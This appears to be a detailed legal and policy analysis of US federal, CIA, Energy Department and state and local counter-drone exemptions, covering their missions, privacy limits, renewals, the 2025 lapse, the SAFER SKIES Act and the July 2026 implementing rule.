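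The Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the FAA, has a say in how the military defines a threat, chooses the sites and develops the six actions. The Defense Secretary must coordinate with the Transportation Secretary and the FAA administrator before issuing guidance "or otherwise implementing" the exemption if that might affect aviation safety or the use of airspace. Since December 2025, if the Transportation Secretary gives notice that the military's methods would harm civil aviation safety, the two secretaries have had to consult on reducing the harm.

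None of these provisions expressly gives the Transportation Department a veto. In its 2017 proposal, the Department of Defense took "coordination" to mean asking for Transportation's views, information and advice, then working together on any problem. Section 130i doesn't define the word or specify that a commander must call the FAA each time he jams a drone, although the phrase "otherwise implementing" could well cover the first use of a new weapon at a base.

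In 2025 Congress also created a standing committee on which the Defense Department, the Attorney General and the FAA must exchange views at least three times a year. The committee cannot approve or forbid a particular action.

### Privacy, damage claims and reports

Military personnel may intercept a drone's communications only as far as necessary to take one of the six actions. They may keep records of those communications only as long as necessary, and for no more than 180 days unless the Secretary decides that an exception applies. The exceptions cover criminal investigations and prosecutions, ongoing security operations, litigation and other federal legal requirements.

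Before December 2025, the Pentagon could keep records past the 180-day limit if they supported "one or more functions of the Department of Defense", which could describe almost anything the military did. The 2025 amendment tightened the limit and narrowed the reasons for sharing communications outside the department, though the Pentagon may still pass them to another federal agency that needs them to counter drones.

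A driver whose car is hit by a falling drone can claim compensation under the Federal Tort Claims Act or the military's own claims procedures, but the claim may fail because the Act generally excludes claims over officials' discretionary decisions. The Act also usually protects employees by making the government the defendant instead, but it does not protect contractors in the same way. In 2017 the Defense Department asked Congress to bar courts from hearing any claim against people, including contractors, who took an authorized action, but section 130i contains no such bar.

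The Pentagon must now publish reports on its counter-drone activities. A twice-yearly report must describe cases in which personnel took any of the six actions. An annual report, first due in June 2026, must give the number of detections, mitigations and interceptions. It must also report any privacy violations and whether personnel acted properly when they destroyed or seized a drone. The two reports replaced briefings to congressional committees, which gave the public no regular figures. The annual report may have a classified annex, so the public may still not learn which site was involved or what equipment the military used.

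The whole exemption expires on 31 December 2030 unless Congress renews it. The notes in the U.S. Code show that before 2025 an expiry date applied only to the part covering the protection of the president, air defence, combat support agencies, special operations and explosives. Congress had moved that date from 2020 to 2023, and then to 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 NDAA* records a Senate proposal to move it to 2027, which Congress did not adopt. The 2030 date is a further extension for that part, but a new limit for the part covering nuclear deterrence, missile defence, military satellites and test ranges, which had no expiry date until the 2025 amendment.

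### Which bases qualify

The exemption does not cover every military base. A covered facility or asset must be in the United States, the Secretary must identify it through a risk assessment, and it must directly relate to a mission on a list in the statute. Congress wrote nine missions into the list in 2017:

- nuclear deterrence;
- missile defence;
- national security space, which includes military satellites;
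- protection of the president or vice president;
- air defence of the United States;
- specified combat support agencies;
- specified special operations;
- making, storing, moving or decommissioning powerful explosives;
- major test ranges.

That list was narrower than some members of Congress wanted. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2017) that July would have covered homeland defence generally, and missions involving assets or information the government had designated as vital to national security.

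In 2025 Congress extended the exemption to cover help for officials who respond to incidents involving nuclear, chemical, biological or similar weapons. It also extended the exemption to other military property to which the public lacks regular, unrestricted access, but only if the Secretary finds that the site is critical to national defence. The Secretary must certify each such site to the Transportation Secretary, the Attorney General and the relevant committees of Congress. The definition now expressly includes people present at a covered site.

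Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana operates nuclear missiles, so it clearly relates to nuclear deterrence. Once the Pentagon has identified the base through a risk assessment, authorized guards may take any of the six actions against a drone that threatens it.

Fort Jackson in South Carolina trains new Army recruits, which is not a listed mission. Before the 2025 amendment, the base could qualify only if something there served a listed mission. Now the Pentagon could also cover it by finding that this particular base is critical to national defence and making the required certification. If it hasn't done so, section 130i does not protect a guard who jams a drone there, even though the base belongs to the military. She would have to rely on self-defence or on exceptions in the criminal laws themselves.

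The military services may not have all applied the list in the same way. According to DroneLife, the 2025 defence act ordered the head of the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, JIATF-401, to identify differences in how the services interpret section 130i and the phrase "covered facility or asset". Congress also gave the Pentagon a year to finish the training and internal procedures at covered sites where it had decided counter-drone operations were necessary. Evidently some sites could have legal permission to stop a drone but lack people ready to do so.

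### The drones over Langley

In December 2023, unidentified drones repeatedly flew over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, home to F-22 fighters, and the military did not shoot them down. Section 130i had been law for seven years by then, so the lack of an exemption cannot by itself explain why.

Langley would first have needed to be a covered facility. A fighter base can qualify if it directly relates to the air defence of the United States, but having valuable aircraft is not enough. The Secretary must also have identified it through a risk assessment. The permission for air defence sites was due to expire on 31 December 2023, and an extension to 2026 became law only on 22 December. Commanders planning a response at the start of that month therefore could not be certain that their permission would continue into 2024.

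The drones also had to pose a threat as the Pentagon defined it. The threat did not have to be imminent, because Congress had left that word out of the statute in 2016. But the Pentagon did not explicitly count unauthorized surveillance of a designated facility as a threat until its later guidance. Action against a drone that watched the fighters without attacking them was therefore harder for a commander to justify in 2023 than it would be now.

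Earlier policy also restricted commanders to engaging drones inside an installation's fence line, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon expands counter-drone authorities beyond ‘fence line’* (2026). A drone could film the runway from outside the fence, or cross the base and leave before anyone had permission to act. Langley is in a populated area with civilian airports nearby, where jamming might disrupt other users and a falling drone might hurt someone. The exemption removes some of the criminal risk of acting, but it doesn't reduce these dangers.

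Langley was one of many bases with unexplained drone flights. A spokesperson for US Northern Command, which oversees homeland defence, reported 230 drone incursions over military installations between September 2023 and September 2024, and about 420 over roughly the same period the next year. The increase may partly reflect better detection, since the figures include only reported incursions.

### From all of title 18 to a list of named laws

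The clause that sets aside the criminal laws has had three versions. The 2016 version let the Defense Department act "notwithstanding any provision of title 18". Title 18 contains most federal crimes, including five of the six main laws. The sixth, the aircraft piracy statute, is in title 49.

Section 1692 of the defence act of December 2017 added the aircraft piracy statute and kept the general reference to "any provision of title 18". Section 1707 of the defence act of 18 December 2025 replaced that reference with the names of the five main laws in the title. It also added contractors to the people the Secretary may authorize.

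In 2017 the Defense Department explained that it preferred the general wording because many provisions of title 18 might conflict with counter-drone work, and its lawyers could not anticipate all of them. A general reference would protect an officer from a law that nobody had thought to list. But it would also exempt officers from laws whose relevance Congress may never have considered. The 2025 wording makes Congress's choice clearer, but leaves officers at risk under any relevant law it omits.

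The laws now outside the exemption include section 1362 of title 18, on military and civil defence communications, which the clause for state and local police also omits. They also include the federal laws on assault and manslaughter, which apply on many bases and could matter if a drone falls on a bystander. Those offences require a guilty state of mind, so an accident during a careful operation would not automatically be a crime.

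The clause also no longer covers the Stored Communications Act, another part of title 18. That act restricts access to communications held by service providers, so it could apply if a base team broke into a company's server to read what a drone had uploaded. But the older exemption probably didn't allow that either, because the first permitted action covers communications used to control the drone. Removing a criminal law from the list matters only when the officer's conduct is one of the six permitted actions.

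None of the enacted versions sets aside the radio-interference laws in title 47. The permission to interfere with a drone's radio communications would still support the argument that Congress meant to allow authorized jamming, even if those laws would otherwise prohibit it. Someone drafting an exemption for action against a rogue AI would also have to choose between naming the laws most likely to apply and covering unforeseen conflicts.

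### The Energy Department and the CIA

The Energy Department's exemption, in the U.S. Code's *Protection of Certain Nuclear Facilities and Assets From Unmanned Aircraft*, still resembles the 2016 version of section 130i. It allows the same six actions and still sets aside all of title 18, but Congress never added the reference to aircraft piracy. An officer who takes over a drone under this exemption could still argue that Congress's express permission rules out the "wrongful intent" that the piracy statute requires.

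In 2025, Congress moved the exemption from section 2661 of title 50 to section 6227 of title 10 and changed which sites it covers. Previously, it covered only sites owned by or contracted to the United States to store or use special nuclear material. It now covers sites owned by or contracted to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. It also covers national security laboratories and weapons factories, whether or not they hold such material. It still does not cover ordinary commercial nuclear power stations.

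According to NNSA's *Counter Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, the FAA has established no-drone zones up to 400 feet above designated sensitive sites. A flight restriction makes an intruding drone easier to identify as suspicious, but it does not authorize anyone to shoot the drone down, so the guards still need the exemption.

Congress gave the CIA its exemption in December 2025, nine years after the Energy Department received one. The *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems National Action Plan Legislative Proposal* (2022) had already proposed separate chapters for the CIA, the Defense Department, the State Department and other agencies. The U.S. Code's *Authority regarding unmanned aircraft systems* allows the CIA's director and personnel to protect certain premises of the CIA and of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies. It does not authorize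 that office's own staff to act.

The six actions are nearly the same, but the conditions are stricter. The threat must be credible, and the premises must not be eligible for protection by another federal agency with counter-drone powers. The CIA director must give Congress a list of the protected areas, which may be classified, and update it by 31 March each year. If the director misses that date, the CIA loses its permission to act until Congress receives the updated list.

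Each time the CIA jams, seizes or destroys a drone, the director or one of a few named deputies must certify that the agency followed the privacy rules. The director must also notify the Attorney General within 30 days. These conditions probably reflect concern about an agency that gathers foreign intelligence intercepting communications inside the United States.

| | Defense Department (10 U.S.C. 130i) | Energy Department (10 U.S.C. 6227) | CIA, including ODNI premises (50 U.S.C. 3515a) |
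|---|---|---|---|
| Who may act | Secretary and authorized troops, employees and trained contractors | Secretary of Energy | CIA director and authorized security personnel |
| Criminal laws set aside | Six named laws | All of title 18, but not the aircraft piracy statute | Six named laws |
| Protected places | Designated sites and assets with a listed mission | Designated nuclear weapons sites | Designated premises, adjacent perimeters and restricted airspace above them |
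| Contact with the FAA about each action | No express rule | No express rule | Beforehand if practicable, otherwise within 24 hours; detection alone excluded |
| Limit on keeping intercepted communications | 180 days, with exceptions | None in the exemption | 180 days, with exceptions |
| Regular reports | Public and congressional | None in the exemption | To Congress every 90 days |
| Expiry date | 31 December 2030 | None | 31 December 2027 |

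### Acting beyond the fence line

In January 2026 the Pentagon announced guidance allowing commanders to act against drones beyond the fence lines of their bases. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had signed it on 8 December 2025, ten days before the amended section 130i became law. Congress had ordered new guidance a year earlier, due in April 2025, to replace memoranda dating back to 2016.

*JIATF-401 Announces Updated Guidance to Counter Drone Threats in the Homeland*, from the Department of War (the Defense Department's new name), describes the changes. Besides removing the fence-line limit, the guidance treats unauthorized surveillance of a designated facility as a threat and lets commanders judge threats from the "totality of circumstances". The secretaries of the military services may designate covered facilities and delegate that power to their service chiefs. Commanders had 60 days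 to write procedures for their own bases.

The Department of War's fact sheet *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland* describes one zone inside the installation and another outside it. The department avoided "overly prescriptive engagement criteria" and gave no maximum distance. According to The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland*, the fact sheet appeared hours before the FAA closed airspace near El Paso, where border officers had used a Pentagon laser.

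The wording of section 130i supports action against drones outside a facility's boundary. The drone must threaten a covered facility or asset, but it need not be above it when someone acts. If the department waits for an armed drone to cross a missile site's fence, it may have too little time to stop the drone. The CIA's exemption is a useful comparison because it became law on the same day as the amendment to section 130i. Congress limited the CIA's exemption to protecting designated premises, adjacent perimeters and the airspace above them, but added no such limit for the Defense Department.

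Distance still matters in deciding whether an action is necessary. A commander would have a weaker case for disabling a drone several miles away than one about to cross the runway, especially if police could find the pilot first. A disabled drone may fall on someone else's property, and a jammer may affect people unconnected to the base. An Army spokesperson told Breaking Defense that commanders were expected to coordinate on any action outside established fence lines.

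Treating surveillance as a threat is also defensible, since the statute protects "security" as well as safety. An unarmed foreign agent could threaten a nuclear base's security by filming its layout. But the Defense Secretary must define threats in consultation with the Transportation Secretary, and neither the announcement nor the fact sheet mentions that consultation. A hobbyist who flies a drone from a public road to film a base may have no hostile purpose. Commanders would still have to show that an action such as jamming was necessary and give due consideration to the operator's rights under the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and bar unreasonable searches and seizures.

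The delegation to the service secretaries is probably also lawful, because the Defense Secretary has a general power to act through other officials in the department. But the service secretaries cannot add missions to the statutory list. Brigadier General Matt Ross, who directs JIATF-401, described the intended sequence to Breaking Defense. A service first decides that an installation falls under section 130i. The base commander then plans which sensors and countermeasures to use, and coordinates with the FAA so that they don't interfere with nearby airports. If no listed mission covers a base, its commander cannot use section 130i inside or outside the fence.

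## The 2018 exemption for Homeland Security and Justice

On 5 October 2018, almost two years after the military received its exemption, Congress gave one to the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice, which include the Secret Service, the FBI and the federal prison service. The exemption was in the Preventing Emerging Threats Act, part of a larger aviation law, and is now section 124n of title 6 of the U.S. Code.

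The response to a drone at the Boston Marathon in April 2024 is an example of the work Congress intended to allow. A man flew the drone in restricted airspace near the finish line. *Safeguarding the Homeland from Unmanned Aerial Systems*, testimony from the Justice Department and the FBI (Wiegmann and Wheeler, 2024), reports that officers and bomb technicians seized the drone in mid-air, landed it and assessed whether it was dangerous.

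### How it differs from the military's exemption

The 2018 exemption allows the same six actions as section 130i, the Defense Department's exemption, but it set aside fewer laws from the start. The 2018 U.S. Code text names only the six main laws, the same list that Congress gave the Defense Department in 2025.

The threat must also be "credible", a word that section 130i does not use. The 2018 text let each department define a credible threat after consulting the Secretary of Transportation, so the word probably restrained them less than it seems to. It would still be hard to define the term to include a drone that agents had already identified as harmless.

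The two departments must coordinate with the FAA whenever an action might affect aviation safety or the use of airspace. Section 130i has no such express rule for individual actions. In practice, Homeland Security's counter-drone office clears each piece of equipment with the FAA for a particular place and time, according to its acting director's testimony, *Securing the Skies* (Willoughby, 2025).

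The largest difference is in the missions. Congress listed these:

- For Homeland Security: border and customs security, the Secret Service's protection of the president and others, and the protection of federal buildings.
- For Justice: the protection of judges, witnesses and certain officials, federal prisons, federal courts and the department's own buildings.
- For either department: designated large events, mass gatherings for which a governor requests help, and active federal investigations, emergency responses or security operations.
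- For the Coast Guard, which is part of Homeland Security: its own authorized missions.

Designated events fall into two categories. National Special Security Events include presidential inaugurations and the State of the Union address. Special Event Assessment Rating events, such as the Super Bowl, are ones Homeland Security has rated for risk and found to justify federal support. The statute presumes that events in both categories, and the people and places the Secret Service protects, are at high risk. Other sites need an individual risk assessment, which must cover nearby air traffic, interference with wireless communications and possible injuries on the ground.

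### Who had no exemption before December 2025

Local police could not use the exemption even at an event it covered. A governor could ask for federal help at a state fair, but the statute allowed that help only "without delegating any authority" to state or local officers. Local officers could look for the pilot while an FBI team watched the drone, but they could not operate the jammer.

The law allowed federal prison officers, but not state ones, to jam a drone carrying phones to inmates. In August 2024 the Justice Department charged 23 people with conspiring to deliver drugs and phones by drone to state prisons in Georgia. Federal prisons did not make full use of this power. Hardee and Torphy told the Senate in July 2025, nearly seven years after the exemption, that 64 of the 121 federal prisons had detection systems and that the department was still planning to install mitigation equipment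 at high-risk prisons, a step they called "long overdue". Federal prisons reported 479 drone incursions and sightings in 2024, up from 23 in 2018, but part of the increase is better counting, because the prison service adopted its reporting policy only in 2018 and has since installed the detectors.

Most airports had no lasting protection either. According to Daskal, the FAA had permission only to test counter-drone equipment, at five airports from 2018 and at other locations from 2024. Congress had not listed the missions of the Transportation Security Administration, the part of Homeland Security that screens passengers. Willoughby reported 162 drone incidents near airports in the first half of 2025, including 11 in which an aircraft took evasive action. In October 2024, a drone stopped some traffic at Chicago O'Hare for 27 minutes.

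Power plants were in a similar position. In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged Skyler Philippi, a Tennessee man, with planning to attack an energy facility with a drone carrying explosives. The exemption allowed temporary protection of an active federal investigation, so the FBI could perhaps have guarded the facility while it pursued Philippi. But the plant's owner could not have done so, and no federal team could have stayed there permanently. Wiegmann and Wheeler therefore slightly overstated the problem when they said that the law gave nobody clear authority to stop a drone threatening such a facility, or even to detect it with some equipment.

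Stadium owners had no exemption, and federal teams came only to the biggest games. Insurance Journal's *Increasing Drone Incidents Near Airports, Stadiums Prompt Alarm, Officials Say* (2025) quotes Willoughby telling senators, "We cover the Super Bowl, right?" before asking about the more than 200 other National Football League games. Route Fifty's *Defense law includes expanded counter-drone authority* reported that the league estimated 2,300 drones had flown illegally around its stadiums in the 2024 season.

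### Requests and protected events

Many of the unprotected events were eligible for protection. Wiegmann and Wheeler told the House in December 2024 that the two departments received "thousands of requests each year" from state and local authorities and lacked the resources to fill them. They compared the FBI's operations with the more than 240,000 events since 2018 at which the law could have allowed protection, but did not give an exact number of requests.

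Hardee and Torphy repeated the comparison seven months later with different figures:

| FBI work at events | December 2024 testimony | July 2025 testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 139 | 73 |
| Drones detected flying illegally | 1,624 | 1,210 |
| Operators located | 500 | 377 |
| Drones on which the FBI attempted mitigation | 129 | 173 |
| Stated share of eligible events | 0.05% | 0.05% |

A running total should not fall, so the two statements must be based on different counts, perhaps of different categories of event. Neither pair of officials explained the change. The July percentage also looks wrong, because 73 operations are about 0.03% of 240,000 events. By either total, the FBI protected fewer than one eligible event in 1,700.

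*Playbook or Rental?*, an analysis of security at the 2026 World Cup by the think tank CSIS, states that stadiums and other venues had asked for help 121,000 times since 2018 and received it 77 times. The departments' testimony contains neither number, and many eligible events probably never asked for help, so the official comparison is safer to use.

Homeland Security's own total is much larger. Willoughby counted nearly 1,500 deployments of counter-drone equipment since 2019, but that includes work at the border and at federal buildings as well as at events. The main constraint on both departments was a shortage of trained people and equipment. A wider exemption would have authorized the same federal teams to protect more places without giving them more time to do it, so the departments also wanted Congress to exempt local police.

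### The New Jersey sightings

In November and December 2024, people across New Jersey reported suspicious drones at night. Daskal, then deputy homeland security adviser, held almost daily meetings about them for several weeks. The FBI opened a tip line, federal agencies sent detection equipment and trained observers, and the FAA restricted flights around power stations and other sites. But Daskal told the Senate that a lack of legal powers and resources had seriously constrained the federal response.

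The legal part of the problem came from the terms of the exemption. A drone over a suburb was usually not threatening a covered facility. The governor could request federal protection for a mass gathering, but not for his whole state. Federal teams could support an investigation or emergency response, but only at a specified place and for a specified time. The state police had no exemption to decode a drone's signals, let alone jam them.

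The exemption was also due to expire on 20 December, and Congress was in the middle of a budget dispute. WHYY's *Federal officials’ authority to track and disable drones set to expire* reported that it was unclear what would happen to the detection systems already in New Jersey. The governor's office referred questions to Homeland Security, which declined to comment. Congress passed a renewal, which the president signed on 21 December.

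Federal agencies found no evidence of crime, malice or foreign involvement. Many of the reported drones were lawful aeroplanes and helicopters, and others were lawful drones. The incoming Trump administration reached a similar conclusion in January 2025. No known attacker, then, escaped because of the gaps in the law. The episode supports wider detection, which might have calmed people sooner, but gives little reason to let more people shoot at objects in the sky.

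### The 2022 proposal

The Biden administration had asked Congress to fill most of these gaps in April 2022. Its draft bill, the *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems National Action Plan Legislative Proposal*, would have extended exemptions to the State Department, the CIA, NASA and the FAA. It would also have broadened the existing exemption for Homeland Security and Justice to set aside any provision of title 18, as well as the aircraft piracy statute. The two departments also wanted permission to protect airports, critical infrastructure and high-risk prisoner transports, and to help each other and the military in emergencies.

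The bill treated detection separately from mitigation for everyone outside the federal government. All state and local police, and the owners of airports and critical infrastructure, could have used detection equipment from a federally approved list. The detection provisions set aside only the four laws on signals, computers and satellites, since detecting a drone does not damage or seize an aircraft. Each user would first have had to issue a written privacy policy.

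Mitigation was to begin as an experiment in which Homeland Security and Justice could have chosen up to 12 state or local police agencies a year for five years, or 60 in all, to jam and seize drones under federal oversight. Each agency would have needed the approval of its governor and of the FAA. The Federal Communications Commission could also have exempted the agencies from parts of the law on radio transmissions. The 2018 exemption does not mention those parts, and the drafters evidently did not want to assume that permission to jam would implicitly override them.

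Congress did not pass the proposal, although it had support from both parties. Senators Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Ron Johnson, a Republican, repeatedly offered a bill to expand the exemptions, most recently in 2024 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Hardee and Torphy said only that Congress had enacted none of the proposals despite "significant progress toward consensus". Near the end of one congressional term, Rob Silvers, a senior Homeland Security official, said expansion would have to wait for the next Congress while the administration tried to save the existing exemption, according to Defense Daily's *Proposed New Counter-UAS Authorities Will Fall To New Congress, DHS Official Says*.

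No official has given a fuller reason why Congress extended the exemption instead of rewriting it, but two features of the process probably contributed. A major rewrite would concern all seven congressional committees that the statute names as overseeing the exemption, which cover homeland security, aviation, communications and the courts. Changing the expiry date was far easier because Congress could add a new date to a temporary spending bill it had to pass anyway, and this removed the immediate pressure to agree on a rewrite.

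### Privacy, journalists and secrecy

An FBI team at a covered event may read the signals controlling a drone without a court order and without suspecting the pilot of a crime. The Wiretap Act and the pen/trap statute would normally restrict this, but the exemption sets both aside. EPIC, the privacy organization, called the departments' powers "broad" in *Federal Government Advises on Federal Laws Potentially Violated When Intercepting Drones* (2020). It also objected that the 2018 aviation law had required a report on surveillance by drones without setting any basic privacy safeguards. The exemption's privacy rules would not address that second objection, because they cover only signals the government intercepts and not what drones record.

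Wiegmann and Wheeler replied to the worry about interception by describing what the equipment collects: the drone's make, model and serial number, its position, its take-off point and the controller's location. It does not extract text messages, e-mails or search histories from the pilot's phone, or let officers listen to calls. Most drones must already broadcast similar information under FAA rules. This reply answers the fear that agents are searching phones well, and it fits the statute's limit to communications "used to control" the drone. It is weaker on anonymity, because the controller's location is usually the pilot's location, and finding the pilot is often the purpose of the operation.

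News drones are a harder case. Suppose a journalist flies one over a protest outside a federal courthouse, which is a covered facility. Agents could decide the drone is a credible threat and land it without asking a judge. The department's guidance must respect the First Amendment, but the journalist could challenge the decision only after the protest was over and the footage lost. The journalist would lose the footage whether the agents had made an honest mistake or used the threat as a pretext. Wiegmann and Wheeler said the administration's bill and the policies under it would limit government action against protected First Amendment activity, but they did not explain how an agent should treat a press drone.

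The public might not learn of such an incident. The departments must brief congressional committees twice a year on their operations, including any damage or injury and any intercepted communications that they shared or kept for more than 180 days. But the exemption does not require them to publish regular figures, as the Defense Department must now do, or to tell pilots that agents have read their drones' signals.

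Willoughby told senators that none of Homeland Security's deployments had infringed Americans' First or Fourth Amendment rights, and that the operations plan for each one includes protections for those rights. But he did not cite an outside review, and pilots cannot complain about interceptions they never learn of. Wiegmann and Wheeler had a better argument for widening the exemption. They said that people outside the exempt departments were already using detection equipment without clear legal permission or any privacy rules, so an exemption with conditions could give pilots more protection than they had.

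### Renewals and the lapse of 2025

Congress gave the exemption a life of four years, so it should have ended on 5 October 2022. Defense Daily's *Bill To Sustain Government Operations Extends DHS, DoJ Counter-Drone Authorities* reported a proposal that September to keep it in force until mid-December as part of a temporary spending bill. The U.S. Code records the later renewals:

| Date of the law | New expiry date |
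|---|---|
| 29 December 2022 | 30 September 2023 |
| 30 September 2023 | 18 November 2023 |
| 17 November 2023 | 3 February 2024 |
| 19 January 2024 | 9 March 2024 |
| 8 March 2024 | 11 May 2024 |
| 16 May 2024 | 1 October 2024 |
| 26 September 2024 | 20 December 2024 |
| 21 December 2024 | 14 March 2025 |
| 15 March 2025 | 30 September 2025 |
| 18 December 2025 | 30 September 2031 |

Hardee and Torphy counted 12 extensions by July 2025, each changing only the date. The table lists nine for that period, and the others were presumably in short spending laws in late 2022. Three renewals became law after the previous expiry date, five days late in May 2024 and one day late in both December 2024 and March 2025. Officers may have had no exemption on those days, unless another temporary law covered the gap.

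Officials warned of disaster as the expiry dates approached. In October 2023 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, told senators that without a renewal the country would be "effectively defenseless" against drones at mass gatherings, airports and critical infrastructure, according to Nextgov's *US would be ‘effectively defenseless’ without counter-drone authority extension, FBI director says* (2023). Most gatherings were already effectively defenseless, because the FBI could cover so few. Willoughby made a less dramatic but more convincing complaint, that repeated short extensions had made it difficult to fund and plan new counter-drone programmes. A department has little reason to buy equipment and train a team for several years if its permission to use the equipment may end in five weeks.

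In September 2025 House Republicans included another extension in a bill to fund the government until 21 November (Bloomberg Government, *Drone Take-Down Powers Extended in Stopgap Spending Proposal*, 2025). Congress did not pass the bill in time, so the government shut down and the exemption lapsed at midnight on 30 September. The dispute was over the budget rather than drones, so a similar exemption for action against a rogue AI could lapse in the same way, even if both parties strongly supported it.

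*Counter-UAS Authority Expires Amid Government Shutdown* (Magill 2025) described the expiry as the loss of federal power to stop drones threatening power plants and airports, although the exemption had never given those sites permanent protection. The certain losses were in the protection of federal prisons, courts, the border and large events. The Justice Department announced that the FBI, the Marshals Service and the prison service "retain detection capabilities" and would help state and local police investigate and prosecute drone crimes, but it did not claim that these agencies could still jam or seize drones.

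The statement about detection left unclear which equipment the department was using. Radar and cameras need no exemption, but in July the same department had warned that a lapse would put its most effective detection equipment in legal doubt too. In October it may have switched to simpler sensors or decided that the risk of decoding signals was acceptable. Homeland Security had predicted that border officers would no longer be able to counter smugglers' drones and that events such as the Super Bowl would be vulnerable. No Super Bowl took place during the lapse, so the second prediction was not tested.

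The exemption was still lapsed on 27 October, when Peters and other senators introduced a bill to restore it for three years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Shutdown Blocks Extension of Drone Fighting Authority* (2025). The exact end of the lapse is less certain. The permanent text of section 124n kept the September expiry date until 18 December, but a temporary spending law could have revived the exemption earlier without changing that text, as the law of December 2022 had done.

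Under the current U.S. Code, the federal departments' exemption lasts until 30 September 2031, and the new exemption for state and local agencies lasts until 31 December 2031. Route Fifty gave 2028 as the end date for the federal exemption, which matches the three years in Peters's October bill but not the law Congress passed.

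## The 2025 extension to state and local police

On 18 December 2025, eleven weeks after the federal exemption lapsed, President Trump signed the SAFER SKIES Act as part of the annual defence law. The Act renewed the 2018 exemption for the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice, and gave state, local, tribal and territorial agencies one of their own. A city police officer may now jam, take over or shoot down a threatening drone without breaking the six main criminal laws, but only after federal training and with equipment from a federal list.

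The amended text also gave the federal departments wider powers. They previously needed a credible threat to a covered facility or asset. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains that they may now also act when necessary to "enforce the law" or "protect the public". Congress did not give local police those extra grounds.

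### What Congress allowed

The local exemption covers the same six actions as the federal one, from detection to destruction. An action must be necessary to mitigate a credible threat to "people, facilities, and assets", to a venue for large gatherings, to critical infrastructure or to a prison. Because the list includes people, the exemption can apply almost anywhere people live, and the main limit is the need for a credible threat. In late 2024, the New Jersey police could not legally decode the signals of a drone over a suburb. Under the new exemption, trained officers could do so if they had reason to think the drone endangered someone.

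Both police and prison agencies qualify. The statutory definition, given in a footnote in the FCC's *Counter-UAS Spectrum Authority for State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement* (2026), includes a private company that runs a prison under contract with a state or local law enforcement agency. Guards at a privately run prison may therefore qualify for an exemption that guards at a privately owned nuclear power station cannot get.

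Congress requires officers to complete training before taking any of the six actions, and only graduates of a federal "national schoolhouse" may jam drones, take them over or use force against them. Officers may use only technology on a list that six federal bodies jointly maintain. Within 48 hours of any mitigation, their agency must notify the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security of the date, time and place, the threat, the type of equipment used and any known effects.

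Under a separate section of the U.S. Code, anyone with counter-drone powers under section 124n who knowingly acts without the required federal coordination faces a civil fine of up to $100,000 per violation, or suspension of those powers. That wording seems to cover federal officers too. The local exemption expires on 31 December 2031.

The new powers came with funding from the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which Security Business' *Safer Skies Act Paves the Way for Drone Defense in the US* (2026) puts at $500 million across 2026 and 2027. States must pass on at least 97% of their grants within 45 days, with a limited exception for statewide needs, according to HSToday's *Safer Skies at All Levels*. Agencies that buy mitigation equipment with the money must have staff whom the FBI has trained or scheduled for training.

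### The July 2026 rule

The exemption could not work without regulations. AAAE's *Drone Mitigation Authorities Included for State and Local Law Enforcement*, an alert from an airport executives' association, noted before the signing that the two departments had 180 days to publish them. The departments released an interim final rule on 1 July 2026, about two weeks late and nearly three weeks into the football World Cup, and it took effect the same day. According to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026), they skipped the usual public consultation because of the deadline and urgent safety needs, and accepted comments afterwards until 4 September. The final version may therefore differ.

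The rule, which appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *6 CFR Part 124*, has two tiers:

| | Detection and warning | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Detect, identify, monitor and track drones; warn pilots; confiscate drones that are no longer flying | Jam, take over, disable or destroy drones |
| Training | Online FBI course and test | The online course, then a residential FBI course |
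| Written plan for the operation | Yes | Yes |
| Advance notice to federal agencies | None if the equipment does not transmit or affect aviation safety | 30 days where feasible |
| Notice to air traffic control | No | Within five minutes, or as soon as practicable |
| Reports | Twice a year | Within 48 hours, and twice a year |

The first tier applies only to equipment that needs the exemption, such as a receiver that decodes a drone's serial number. Any police department can still use cameras, microphones and infrared sensors without taking the FBI's course. It can also use radar, but may need permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) because radar transmits radio signals.

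Officers with only the first certificate may not interfere with a flying drone, even in an emergency, because the rule's emergency exception covers only agencies that already have mitigation-certified staff and approved equipment. An officer without the mitigation certificate who shot down a drone diving at a crowd would have to rely on the ordinary defence of protecting others, as she would have before 2025.

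The rule also defines a credible threat, which the 2018 law had left to each department. A reasonable person with the officer's training must be able to conclude that the drone poses a risk the officer can put into words. Evidence may include an unusual payload, a flight towards the crowd or a pilot's failure to answer warnings. A history of illegal flights at the same place is not enough by itself, because the officer needs some current sign that this particular drone is dangerous before mitigation. Officers may not count activity protected by the First Amendment as evidence of a threat. This gives a journalist filming a protest a better argument than she had under the 2018 text, but she could still make it only after losing the footage.

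### From application to first takeover

Suppose a city police department wants to protect a stadium during an event on Sunday 15 November 2026. The chief adopts a written policy, the city's lawyers review it, and the department certifies on a federal website that the policy covers the required points. The department must also name a senior official to approve operations and tell the public that officers may use counter-drone equipment. The FBI can audit the policy later but does not approve it in advance. The rule sets no time limit for this stage, and a city with a slow legal office could take months.

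The officer who will operate the equipment takes the free online course and gets her certificate as soon as she passes. She also needs the FAA's remote pilot certificate, which commercial drone pilots hold. She then spends two weeks at the FBI's National Counter-UAS Training Center at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama. The instructors test her on each type of equipment the course covers, and she may later use only those types, so an officer trained only on jammers could not use a net gun.

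A department must choose its equipment using two lists, one of approved categories of technology and one of approved models. Once the list of models has entries for a category, the department may use only those models. Until then, it may use any product in the category if the operator has the right certificate and the manufacturer's training. This flexibility does not help much with equipment that transmits, because the FCC's general permission covers only listed models. A department with an unlisted jammer would need its own permission from the FCC.

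The department must notify the federal agencies by 16 October, 30 days before the event. The notice must confirm the operator's certification, so she should have finished her course by then. The two-week course and the notice period take about six weeks, plus any wait for a place at Redstone. The rule allows shorter notice when 30 days is not feasible, but the agencies must still have time for their reviews.

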